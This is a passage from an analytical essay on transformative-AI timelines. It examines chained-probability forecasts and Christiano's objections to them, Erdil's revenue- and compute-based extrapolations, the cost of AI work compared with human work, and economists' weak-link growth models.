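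Nearly two-thirds of that 16% comes from the lowest level of need, at which about ten H100s could do one person's work. The 16% excludes several combinations that cost almost exactly $25, including the fairly likely one of 10^17 FLOP per second on chips ten times better than the H100. Counting them would raise the total to about 25%.

### How joint requirements delay a date

Other bottleneck forecasts mostly use the same arithmetic with vaguer inputs. Suppose each of the four requirements that dominate the debate (data, reliability, physical deployment and long-horizon planning) has a 50% chance of being met by 2035. If they are independent, so meeting one doesn't change the odds of meeting the others, the chance of meeting all four is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If the same advance would bring all four, the chance is 50%. For four independent requirements to have an even chance of all being met,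 each needs a probability of about 84%.

Having to meet several requirements can delay a forecast by a decade. Suppose the uncertainty about each requirement's date follows a bell curve centred on 2035, with a standard deviation of 10 years. Each requirement then has about an 84% chance of being met by 2045. If there are four requirements and they are independent, the chance that all four are met by then is about 50%, which makes 2045 the median date. With ten independent requirements, each must have a 93% chance of being met for the chance of meeting all ten to reach 50%, and the median moves to about 2050. A forecaster who expects general capability to meet every requirement at once stays at 2035. People can therefore agree about each requirement and still give dates 10 or 15 years apart.

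Between these extremes, the result depends on how strongly the dates are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the chance of having all four by 2035 is 20%. Correlation matters more when the list is longer. For ten requirements, the same correlation gives a 9% chance, compared with 0.1% if the dates are independent.

Forecasters who extrapolate compute trends in effect assume that all the requirements share a common cause, which is growth in effective compute. Progress in coding agents in late 2025 gives this assumption some support, because models became more reliable and better at long tasks at the same time. But that progress is much weaker evidence that robots and power stations will arrive on the same schedule.

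### Whether the multiplication is sound

Some critics of the 0.4% objected that one may multiply probabilities only if the events are independent. That is wrong if the probabilities are conditional, as these are. For any three events, however closely related,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The calculation is therefore valid if transformative AI really needs every item on the list and each conditional figure is right.

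Conditional probabilities are hard to estimate because the forecaster has to imagine a world in which all the earlier steps have succeeded. In the example with four requirements and a correlation of 0.5, the conditional probabilities are 50%, 67%, 75% and 80%. They rise because each success is a sign that AI is going well generally. The five technical figures in the 2043 forecast, 60%, 40%, 16%, 60% and 46%, don't rise in this way. This doesn't prove a mistake, since some steps may be harder than others. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also explain that their figure for chips and power would have been substantially lower without the condition.

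At least one estimate, though, seems not to have been conditioned properly. The risk from war depends heavily on Taiwan, where manufacturers made nearly all of the most advanced chips. But the estimate is conditional on the world already expanding chip production enormously, and a critic pointed out that Taiwan would probably matter much less in such a world. Sanders conceded that the estimate might be too closely tied to where factories stood in 2023.

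Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the general danger that anyone who lists enough stages can make almost any outcome look unlikely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss the best-known case themselves. In 2015 Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, and concluded that his chance of winning it was about 2%. A defender of the method replied that businesses routinely multiply stages to estimate how many visitors will become customers, and that this works fairly well. A couple of famous failures are a good reason to check each step, but they can't show that the method is biased, and a critic still has to find the step that is wrong.

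Paul Christiano's objections are more serious, because using conditional probabilities doesn't answer them. He argued that the chain leaves out other routes to transformative AI. AI that could do research and development, even if it were expensive and useless at physical work, might help design the cheap chips and robots that the later steps require. If transformative AI can arrive without one of the listed items, its probability is the chance that it arrives with that item plus the chance that it arrives without it, and the product includes only the first.

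Sanders replied that he expected AI to speed up research, but not by orders of magnitude before it was close to transformative. He thought money was scarcer than talent, because companies could already hire many more clever people to work on AI and chose not to. He agreed with Christiano that their biggest disagreement was probably about how fast AI would improve itself.

Christiano also objected that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, the sum of five independent, normally distributed quantities has a 50% chance of being above its average, but the chance that all five are above their own averages is only 3%. If the sum is what matters, requiring every quantity to be above average gives far too low a probability. Sanders responded that his probabilities were conditional. Christiano said this didn't help, and he was right, because conditional probabilities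 would only correct the estimate of the chance that all five are above average, not give the chance that their sum is.

The forecast does allow some strengths to make up for weaknesses within a step. Efficient software can offset mediocre chips in the 16% estimate, and a chip shortage matters less in the 46% estimate if AI needs little computation. The forecast allows no such offset between the AI and its robot body, although Christiano thought a sufficiently capable AI could manage with existing robots. Sanders doubted that existing robots were good enough for most jobs. He pointed out that plenty of people would steer a robot remotely for $1 an hour, but hardly any employers pay them to.

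Another weakness is that five of the ten steps describe events that could slow AI down, while none describes an event that could speed it up. A critic proposed adding three that could: an international race to build AGI, key discoveries by an expensive superintelligence, and an investment boom. If each had a 5% chance of putting a late world back on schedule, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. Sanders called this very reasonable. The 5% may be too high if most late worlds are decades behind, but even 1% for each event would bring the total to about 3%.

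### The dispute over brain compute

Christiano doubted the brain estimate most. Vision occupies a large share of the brain, so the estimate implies that human-level vision should take millions of times more computation than anyone had used for it, yet machines already matched people on a range of visual tests. He also doubted that a neuron's complexity contributes much useful computation, because synapses have many other functions.

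Christiano also tested the forecast against self-driving cars. The forecast implies about a 12% chance of having AI by 2043 that can match a human brain using 10^17 FLOP per second. If driving takes a tenth of the brain, then driving with 10^16 should be about as unlikely, and Christiano thought existing self-driving cars used closer to 10^14. On these numbers, the cars had far too little computation to succeed, so their failures in 2023 are weak evidence about whether the right algorithms exist. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used slow progress on driving to support their 60% probability that the right algorithms will be found.

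Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change the estimate much. Self-driving cars in 2023 handled unmapped routes, unusual signs and heavy snow poorly, and he thought handling them well might require orders of magnitude more computation. He was willing to lower the brain estimate by a factor of 10 to 100, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. He also noted that the comparison between neurons and artificial units works in both directions, since it probably takes many synapses to imitate one artificial unit.

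Christiano's argument is the stronger one. The number of artificial units needed to imitate a neuron measures how hard neurons are to copy, which may have little to do with how hard it is to do a brain's work in some other way. Moving the whole range of requirements down by a factor of 10,000, centring it a little above Cotra's figure, raises the 16% to about 56%.

### The product with more generous numbers

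By late 2026, several of the steps look easier than they did in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought then that AI algorithms were missing something fundamental, partly because models were so unreliable. Programmers now hand whole projects to AI, so their 60% probability for the algorithms step looks low. Self-driving has improved too. Fortune (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* that the company was providing more than half a million driverless rides a week. This progress in self-driving is weaker evidence against the forecast than it might seem, because Sanders said in 2023 that robotaxis all over the United States by 2030 would fit his view.

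The cost step has also changed. AI programmers cost far less than $250,000 an hour, so at least some skilled work takes much less computation than the brain estimate suggests. We don't yet know how much computation the remaining work will take.

Chip production has grown much faster than the forecast assumed. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $16 billion a year in early 2023, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called growth of 50% a year "blistering". At that rate, the revenue would now be about $70 billion a year. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, which is equivalent to about $430 billion a year in data-centre revenue. Higher prices probably account for part of the increase, so the number of wafers will have grown less than revenue.

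A reader who finds all this persuasive might revise the forecast as follows. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Old figure | New figure | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | – | – | 0.4% |
| AI needs 10,000 times less computation | 16% | 56% | 1.4% |
| Chips and power are therefore sufficient | 46% | 98% | 3% |
| Algorithms are very likely | 60% | 95% | 5% |
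| Faster learning is likely | 40% | 80% | 9% |
| All five derailments are less likely | 38% together | 60% together | 15% |
| Only remote work counts, so robots drop out | 60% | Not needed | 25% |

No single change raises the chance above 2%, and the reader has to accept nearly all of them to reach 10%. Even the 25% in the last row is lower than the forecasts of people known for expecting late dates. Erdil's median for full automation of remote work was about 2045, which implies a chance not far below 50% by 2043. To match his figure, a reader would have to raise the remaining probabilities further or allow for routes that the chain leaves out. Sanders and Christiano disagree mainly about how fast AI improves itself, which affects both those probabilities and the omitted routes. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic supports Christiano's view, at least on AI research.

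## The case from revenue and the cost of running AI workers

Erdil's median for full automation of remote work is about 20 years from April 2025. He extends a trend, as the compute forecasters do, but he uses revenue instead of compute, and he doesn't multiply requirements together. He then separately estimates how much computation all the AI workers would need. When Patel interviewed him that month, Erdil was launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so he is not sceptical about automation as such.

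### Why revenue, and why $20 trillion

Erdil objects to the common argument that AI must be close to doing all remote work because it has improved so much in five years. He says the people who make it never specify which trend they are extending. No benchmark measures the ability to do remote jobs in general. Labour's share of the US economy ought to fall as AI replaces workers, but extending that trend would put AI a century or more away from doing all remote work. Most people instead extrapolate from how clever the models seem, and nobody knows how clever a model has to seem before it can do remote jobs.

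Revenue has a clear unit and reflects what customers think the work is worth. In an Epoch AI podcast released a month before Erdil's article, Erdil and his then colleague Matthew Barnett, who had some of the shortest timelines at Epoch AI, agreed that most of AI's economic value would come from widespread use for ordinary work. Mathematicians earn a tiny share of all wages, so a model can excel at mathematics and still bring in little money. Erdil chose Nvidia's revenue because the company publishes accounts every quarter and sells chips to AI companies, large technology companies and other data-centre owners.

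Erdil derived the threshold from wages. US workers receive about 60% of GDP, and economists Dingel and Neiman estimated in 2020 that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. That comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. The US accounts for about a quarter of the world economy, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide. He cut this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

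### Three ways to extend the trend

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to January 2025 was about $39 billion, or $157 billion a year. The annual figure would have to double seven times to reach $20 trillion. Erdil extended the exponential trend and estimated that this would take seven to eight years. But he noticed that growth since early 2023 had been linear, with each quarter adding about $20 billion of annualised revenue. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take 250 years, which he considered clearly too pessimistic.

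Erdil settled on a path in between. Under linear growth, the growth rate halves each time revenue doubles. He assumed it would fall by about 30% instead, because industries that grow this fast usually slow down. Internet companies' combined revenue, for example, rose from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, roughly ten doublings in ten years. In the 25 years since, it has doubled at most twice more after inflation.

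If the growth rate falls by a fraction *s* with each doubling, every doubling takes *r* = 1/(1 − *s*) times as long as the one before. When the first takes a year, *n* doublings take

(*r*^*n* − 1)/(*r* − 1) years.

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, or $463 billion a year. That leaves 5.4 doublings.

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years to $20 trillion, from early 2025 | Years to $20 trillion, from late 2026 |
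|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 7 |
| 20% | 15 | 9 |
| 30% (Erdil's assumption) | 26 | 14 |
| 40% | 52 | 23 |

Without a slowdown, the date stays at about 2032. With Erdil's slowdown, it moves from about 2051 to about 2040. He wrote that the exact figure of 30% didn't matter, because any slowdown would put full automation decades away. But in the table, a 20% slowdown put it only 15 years away even from his own starting point, and now puts it nine years away.

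The last column assumes that the slowdown is only starting now, so the next doubling takes a year again. This assumption favors early dates. If growth had slowed since early 2025, as Erdil assumed, the next doubling would take about 21 months and the threshold would still be 24 years away. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on which path Nvidia has followed.

| Quarter ended | Actual | Linear path | Slowing path | Exponential path |
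|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $157 billion | $157 billion | $157 billion | $157 billion |
| January 2026 | $272 billion | $237 billion | $315 billion | $315 billion |
| October 2026 | $463 billion | $297 billion | $467 billion | $530 billion |

All figures are annualised, and both curved paths start with one doubling a year. The linear path was clearly wrong, because the latest quarter alone added $78 billion of annualised revenue, nearly four times what that path predicted. Erdil's slowing path matches the October figure almost exactly after 21 months, but growth sped up over the period instead of slowing. Revenue rose 73% in the year to January 2026, according to Nvidia, and 103% in the year to October.

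There are some signs that a slowdown may be coming. According to NDTV's *Nvidia Reports $115 Billion In First Earnings Without Jensen Huang*, the company expects revenue to grow by 75% next year. A doubling would then take 15 months, which stretches the 14 years to about 17. Nvidia also forecasts $130 billion for the current quarter, but NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings* notes that this quarter has an extra week. Per week, the forecast is only about 4% above the last quarter. (Nvidia beat its previous forecast by 7%, so the real figure may well be higher.)

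Chip sales are also an indirect measure of what AI can do, because they reflect how much buyers expect to earn from it. Nvidia expects the leading AI companies to provide only about 15% of its data-centre revenue this year. If investors lost confidence, chip orders could collapse while the models kept improving.

### What AI companies earned in 2026

AI companies' own revenue is a closer measure of what customers pay for AI work. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI’s most important number* that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026.

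In 2023 Erdil thought that in ten years leading AI companies might be earning $30 billion to $100 billion a year. By the time of the podcast he had moved the date up to 2028 or 2029, and he told Barnett that his mistake about revenue was probably the most informative thing he had learned over the previous year, more so than progress in mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic each passed $30 billion a year in 2026, which by Erdil's own standard is a reason to shorten his timeline again.

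Growth has since slowed. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). It grew by about 144% from the first quarter to the second and by 47% from the second to the third. In July, Wiblin pointed out that naively extending Anthropic's recent trend would make its revenue equal to world GDP in early 2028. One quarter later, growth had already fallen below that trend, much as Erdil would have predicted.

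OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). People familiar with the matter largely blamed the weak launch of GPT-6.2. Two flat months after one disappointing model are little evidence of a lasting slowdown, and even growth of 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year.

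The AI companies' combined revenue of $105 billion has to double 7.6 times to reach $20 trillion. If it kept quadrupling every year, it would get there in mid-2030. If the growth rate instead fell by 30% with each doubling, as Erdil assumes, it would take 16 years, until about 2042. Nvidia's revenue has grown at a very different speed but gives similar dates, 2032 without the slowdown and 2040 with it. The date therefore depends much more on whether growth slows than on which revenue series is used.

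Erdil expects a slowdown mostly because of the history of other industries. He thinks AI will eventually break from that pattern, because automated firms will reinvest their output in more chips, factories and research. He expects this feedback to become strong only after AI has automated much of the economy, since he doubts that AI researchers could speed up progress enough through software alone. He still gave about a 30% chance that remote work would be fully automated within ten years.

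### How many brains' worth of computation

Erdil's second argument is about the supply of inference compute. AI learns from examples less efficiently than people do, and its advantage in speed and cost has been shrinking as the tasks get harder. He concludes that the first AI systems able to do all remote work will need at least as much computation as the brains of the people who do that work now.

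Erdil estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, which makes roughly 10^25 for everyone alive. If chips keep improving at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 operations in 20 years. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10^33 operations a year, or about 10^26 per second. That is ten times the total for all human brains, and he considers it a good default point at which to expect AI work to become more economically important than human work. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations per second, the equivalent of 4 million brains.

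The dates could be much earlier than this calculation suggests. Remote workers are a small part of the world's 8 billion people. If they earned $50,000 a year on average, $20 trillion would pay 400 million of them. Their brains would perform 4 × 10^23 operations per second, which is 250 times less than 10^26. Wiblin reports that the world's available compute is tripling every year. If it kept tripling from Erdil's 2024 figure, it would match 400 million brains in early 2029 and all 8 billion in late 2031.

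Erdil's path requires far slower growth. Spending on Nvidia's chips would have to rise only 26% a year to go from about $100 billion in 2024 to $10 trillion in 20 years. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is already running at $430 billion a year, so about a third of that increase, measured on a logarithmic scale, has happened in two years.

The argument would be stronger if AI turned out to need much more computation than a brain. If compute triples every year, each extra factor of ten adds about two years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of at least 10^20 operations per second for a brain would add about ten years. Compute for 400 million workers is also no use until someone has trained a model that can do their jobs.

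### Moravec's paradox

Erdil expects AI workers to be expensive at first because of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Tasks that people find hard, such as arithmetic, are often easy to automate, while tasks almost anyone can do, such as picking up a fork, are often very hard to automate. The usual explanation is that evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years but has had almost no time to refine our ability to do arithmetic.

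In the podcast, Erdil used chess to suggest a way to tell the two kinds of task apart. Going from a decent club player's level to the world champion's took about a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency. People's brains differ very little in size or energy use, so such a wide gap in skill suggests that evolution never optimised the brain for chess. Evolution has probably optimised the brain more for tasks that people all do about equally well, and matching people at those should take more computation. Barnett gave assembling IKEA furniture as an example of such a task. Erdil thinks common sense and the ability to adapt a plan when circumstances change belong in the same group, and most jobs depend on them.

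Computers' advantage over people should shrink as automation reaches more ordinary work. Erdil estimated in 2025 that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at tasks that require a model to act over many steps, such as the web research and report writing done by OpenAI's Deep Research.

Erdil found support for this in AI revenue. In early 2025 the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of a few million Nvidia H100s, and the AI industry earned perhaps a few tens of billions of dollars a year. That is about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, close to the world's economic output per person. This figure had not risen since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had become far more capable. Erdil saw no reason for it to rise much before broad automation and wouldn't have been surprised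 if it fell by 2030.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at least 14-fold between the start of 2025 and August 2026, while the world's compute, which triples every year, grew about sixfold. Revenue per chip must therefore have more than doubled, to somewhat more than $20,000 if Erdil's starting figure was right. This is a rough estimate that leaves out every other seller of AI.

Anthropic's accounts support the same conclusion. Financial Express reports that the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was up about 1,200% on a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure was up 329%. Each dollar of compute therefore brought in about three times as much revenue as a year earlier. Chip rental prices are further evidence. Old chips normally get cheaper, but according to Wiblin, the price of renting an H100 rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026,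 even as large numbers of newer and better chips became available. Customers' demand for AI work grew faster than the supply of chips.

### What AI costs compared with a person

If Moravec's paradox were already having an effect, AI's cost advantage over people should shrink as it takes on longer tasks, a possibility Ord had raised. If AI agents complete tasks three times as long each year and the cost per task also triples, they stay equally cheap relative to people. They gradually lose their advantage if the cost rises faster than that.

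Redwood Research compared the cost of AI and human work on METR's software tasks in 2026. Wiblin reports that the cost of getting AI to complete a task successfully stayed at around 3% of what a person would cost, even as the tasks became much longer. The models generate hundreds or thousands of times more text while working than they did several years ago, mainly because people give them bigger tasks, which would also take a person longer. Wiblin has largely withdrawn his January claim that AI was on its way to becoming uneconomical.

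This is good evidence against a cost squeeze in software so far, but weaker evidence against Erdil's estimate of the computation involved, because chips are cheap compared with programmers. If a programmer costs $100 an hour, 3% of that is $3, which rents roughly one H100 for an hour. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so AI can cost 3% of a person's wage while using about as much computation as Erdil attributes to a brain.

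METR's benchmark also leaves out most of what makes remote work expensive to automate. Its tasks are well-specified problems in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and the people METR timed had never seen the code before. Wiblin thinks an employee who knew the code well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time, and in those cases the 3% would become 30%. The cost per success also excludes tasks that the AI never completes. METR's rule of thumb is that when a model succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length, about a third of those tasks are ones it fails every time. An employer has to keep someone to identify and do these tasks.

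Low costs also make the $20 trillion threshold doubtful. If AI did all of today's remote work at 3% of today's wages, it would cost $600 billion a year, not much more than Nvidia's current annualised revenue. Customers would surely buy far more work at that price, and a shortage of chips could keep the price up, so nobody knows what revenue would be at full automation. But the threshold could easily be too high by a factor of two or more. Halving it brings the date forward by one year on the exponential path and by about five on Erdil's slowing path.

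### Barnett's replies

Barnett accepted many of Erdil's observations about what models couldn't do but still expected the necessary capabilities in 10 to 15 years. In 2023 Erdil had put full automation of remote work 40 years away. He put it about 30 years away in the podcast, and about 20 in an article he published a month later. In the podcast Barnett asked why, if new evidence kept shortening his timeline, he didn't "update all the way", since a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised his view often enough to show a bias. This was a fair answer in early 2025, but the revenue figures for 2026 have since surprised him in the same direction.

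Barnett also argued from the order in which AI had gained abilities: games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, then mathematics and reasoning. If only three or four such domains were left, AI would master them in 10 to 15 years at the same pace. Erdil replied that the first three had required a billionfold increase in training compute, and that developers could increase it only about another thousandfold by 2030. He expected that to be enough for AI to master one more domain, probably not the ability to act independently. He also doubted that so few domains were left, because each time AI overcame a weakness, people noticed another.

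Barnett and Erdil also disagreed about how to interpret the models' mistakes. In one puzzle, a password was in one of 16 numbered files, and the instructions said that if a file was empty, every file with a lower number was empty as well. Only the last file could contain the password, but reasoning models paid to open files at random. Barnett expected developers to fix all errors of this kind within a few years. Erdil thought it would take longer, since models that solved the old puzzles kept failing at new ones that people would find no harder. He said that clear, rapid improvement in models' ability to act independently, for example in playing unfamiliar Pokémon games, would change his mind more than revenue would. The coding agents of late 2025 provided some of that evidence earlier than he expected, though only for software.

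Barnett's most important reply was that AI may have earned little so far because most jobs need several abilities together, so a model that lacks even one can't replace a worker. In that case revenue would grow modestly until developers added the last missing ability, then jump, and a smooth curve fitted to the early years would give too late a date. Erdil agreed that one couldn't simply extrapolate from AI's past impact. He thought that solving long-term coherence alone might bring in trillions of dollars a year, but he didn't expect it to cause explosive growth, because he believed the lack of other abilities would still hold back the economy.

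## The economists' case from weak links

Growth economists have a formal version of Erdil's argument that missing abilities would hold back the economy. In their terms, a weak link is an essential task whose low output limits total output. Many of them expect weak links to keep growth modest for decades, however capable AI becomes.

One reason is that average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the internet changed that rate. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, still thinks AI will probably be the most transformative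 technology of the modern era. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) raises the possibility that it took all the inventions of those 150 years just to keep growth at 2%.

### What happens when some tasks become free

The usual model combines the output of many tasks into total output:

*Y* = (Σ *α*ᵢ *Y*ᵢ^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)).

Here *Y*ᵢ is the output of task *i* and *α*ᵢ is its weight. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If *σ* is below 1, every task is essential. At *σ* = 0.5 both exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes

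1/*Y* = Σ *α*ᵢ/*Y*ᵢ.

*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient by Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang, describes a hypothetical economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. Suppose each has a weight of one half and an output of 1, so total output *Y* is also 1. If AI makes writing ten times as productive, 1/*Y* falls to 0.05 + 0.5 and output rises to 1.82. A hundredfold increase raises output to 1.98. Even unlimited writing would only double total output, because people still want buildings.

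In general, if tasks that account for a share *s* of spending become free and unlimited, output rises by the factor

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)),

which is simply 1/(1 − *s*) at *σ* = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this formula to software, which is about 2% of the US economy, and to cognitive work, which they take to be a third of it. The table adds some larger shares.

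| Share of spending on tasks that become free | Output at *σ* = 0.3 | Output at *σ* = 0.5 | Output at *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

Most of the gain comes from making the last tasks free. At *σ* = 0.5, output doubles each time the share of tasks that still cost something halves. Making the first half of all tasks free adds as much as the economy originally produced, while going from 98% to 99% adds fifty times as much. If AI advanced at a steady pace, making another 10% of today's tasks free every year, the economy would grow 11% in the first year, 20% in the fifth and 100% in the ninth.

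The formula assumes that nothing else changes, so people who used to do the free tasks stay idle. In practice, many would move to the remaining work. If cognitive work became free and every cognitive worker took up a manual job, the labour available for manual tasks would double. Output would then rise by about 48% instead of 19% at *σ* = 0.3, and it would double at *σ* = 0.5. The gain would still be limited because the economy would have no more machines or buildings than before.

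### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Christopher Tonetti, his colleague at Stanford, first use the model to explain the past. In the model, firms switch a task from people to machines once machines become cheaper. The two cost the same at that moment, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines keep getting better at the task, while people mostly don't.

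For US private businesses from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Capital earned 35% of income on average, so this faster improvement added about 1.3 points a year to productivity growth. Total factor productivity, which measures growth that more workers, more machines and better education don't explain, rose by 1.2% a year. Machines' faster improvement therefore accounts for essentially all of that rise.

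Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but firms had never given them any new tasks. At least 87% of the productivity growth would have disappeared. Machines would have become very good at the third of tasks they already did, but the other two-thirds would have held back output. In this account, automation matters a great deal, mainly because it keeps spreading to new tasks.

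The 87% depends on an unusual measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate what fraction of them machines did in each period. Its estimates of the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to about 80% in 2023. If automation had actually been half as fast, the estimated advantage of machines would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the result would disappear. The choice of *σ* matters less. Lowering it from 0.3, the value they use, to 0.1 reduces the lost growth to 57%.

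### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. This raises output, which funds more research and so produces more ideas. Tasks that still need people slow the loop.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of the private business sector. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. For the next 75 years, growth is almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of tasks forever.

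The second simulation assumes the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, growth keeps accelerating once the last weak links are gone, and income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so the model is no longer useful by then.

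Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which is approximately

Φ = (*h* + *x*/(1 − *σ*)) / *g*.

Here *h* is how fast people improve at their tasks (0.5% a year), *x* is the proportion of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, and *g* is the growth rate of total output (3%). This applies when the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a constant rate if Φ is below 1.

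The computer industry's automation rate of 4% a year gives a Φ of about 2. The private business sector's rate of 1.7% gives about 0.95, which is so close to 1 that even this cautious simulation would eventually reach growth of 19% a year, though it would take far longer than a century. At *σ* = 0.5, with the other inputs unchanged, Φ would be about 1.3 and growth would explode here too. Jones and Tonetti's conclusion that growth accelerates slowly is therefore more robust than any conclusion about its eventual rate.

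The figures also differ between drafts, and those above come from the draft of March 29. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put income at 19% above trend by 2060, rather than 13%, and found that freezing automation in 1950 would have removed essentially all productivity growth. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarised their February talk as predicting a delay of about 75 years before explosive growth. By May 1, Jones's slides showed growth of 13% by 2040 in the fast simulation, which he now called "Moore's Law Everywhere". Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change again.

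### Which tasks hold out

The results of a weak-link model depend heavily on which tasks AI can take over and when. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) contrasts the views of Acemoglu and Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. Acemoglu expects AI to raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, while growth in Korinek's scenarios reaches 18% a year. The gap is more than 200-fold per year, not the 25-fold that AI Frontiers reports by comparing Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's annual rate.

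Acemoglu divides tasks into easy and hard ones. An easy task, such as transcribing a recording or working out a tax return, has an objective measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers is hard because the right action depends heavily on context and it may take a long time to find out whether it worked. Without a clear measure of success, Acemoglu argues, AI can only imitate what an average person does. As AI takes over the easy tasks, workers move into health care, education and skilled trades, where it helps little, and economy-wide productivity barely rises.

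Korinek replies that difficulty is a continuum. Checking a diagnosis is harder than checking a transcript, which is harder than checking a sum, and he expects AI to progress from the easier tasks to the harder ones as developers add compute and data. A "hard" task would then be only one that AI learns to do later.

The evidence does not yet settle which view is right. AI Frontiers mentions that AI has passed medical licensing and bar exams. People often consider these exams hard, but they have marking schemes, so by Acemoglu's definition they are closer to the easy tasks. Progress in coding agents is better evidence for Korinek, although it relied on automatic checks, which hard tasks lack.

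The model that Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published through Anthropic's research institute shows how much depends on the assumptions about AI. They set *σ* at 0.5 and approximate the rise in productivity by multiplying labour's share of income, the proportion of tasks AI affects, the proportion of that work people actually do with AI, and the gain each time they use it. In their middle scenario for 2030, this gives

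0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or about 3%. GDP rises by more than that, because firms also invest in extra machines.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows 15% a year. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but the extreme one shows that if AI takes over enough work quickly enough, growth can be very fast despite weak links, even while many tasks still need people.

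AI Frontiers proposes wages as a test. It says Acemoglu is right if copywriters' pay falls while nurses, teachers and tradespeople remain valuable. But in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, cognitive workers earn 11.5% less in 2030 than they would without AI, while workers such as electricians and builders earn 34% more. Falling pay for copywriters and rising pay for electricians would therefore fit both views. A better test would be how quickly AI spreads into work with no clear measure of success.

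Ramani and Wang doubt that growth can accelerate greatly unless AI also gets much better at physical work. They apply the same reasoning to research. If AI can summarise papers but a person still has to pipette fluids into test tubes, the next paper can't be finished until the pipetting is done. They also think much of what experts know is unrecorded. As a journalist and an AI researcher, they often came across questions that an expert could answer well but that no book or website covered.

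Later events have weakened the case for some of the technical obstacles in their essay. They cited an estimate that another tenfold increase in compute would take hundreds of billions of dollars, an impractical amount, yet customers now spend that much on Nvidia's data-centre products every year. But their main argument doesn't depend on that estimate. They hold that the obstacles are stronger in combination, because AI has to transform every essential sector and every step of innovation before growth takes off.

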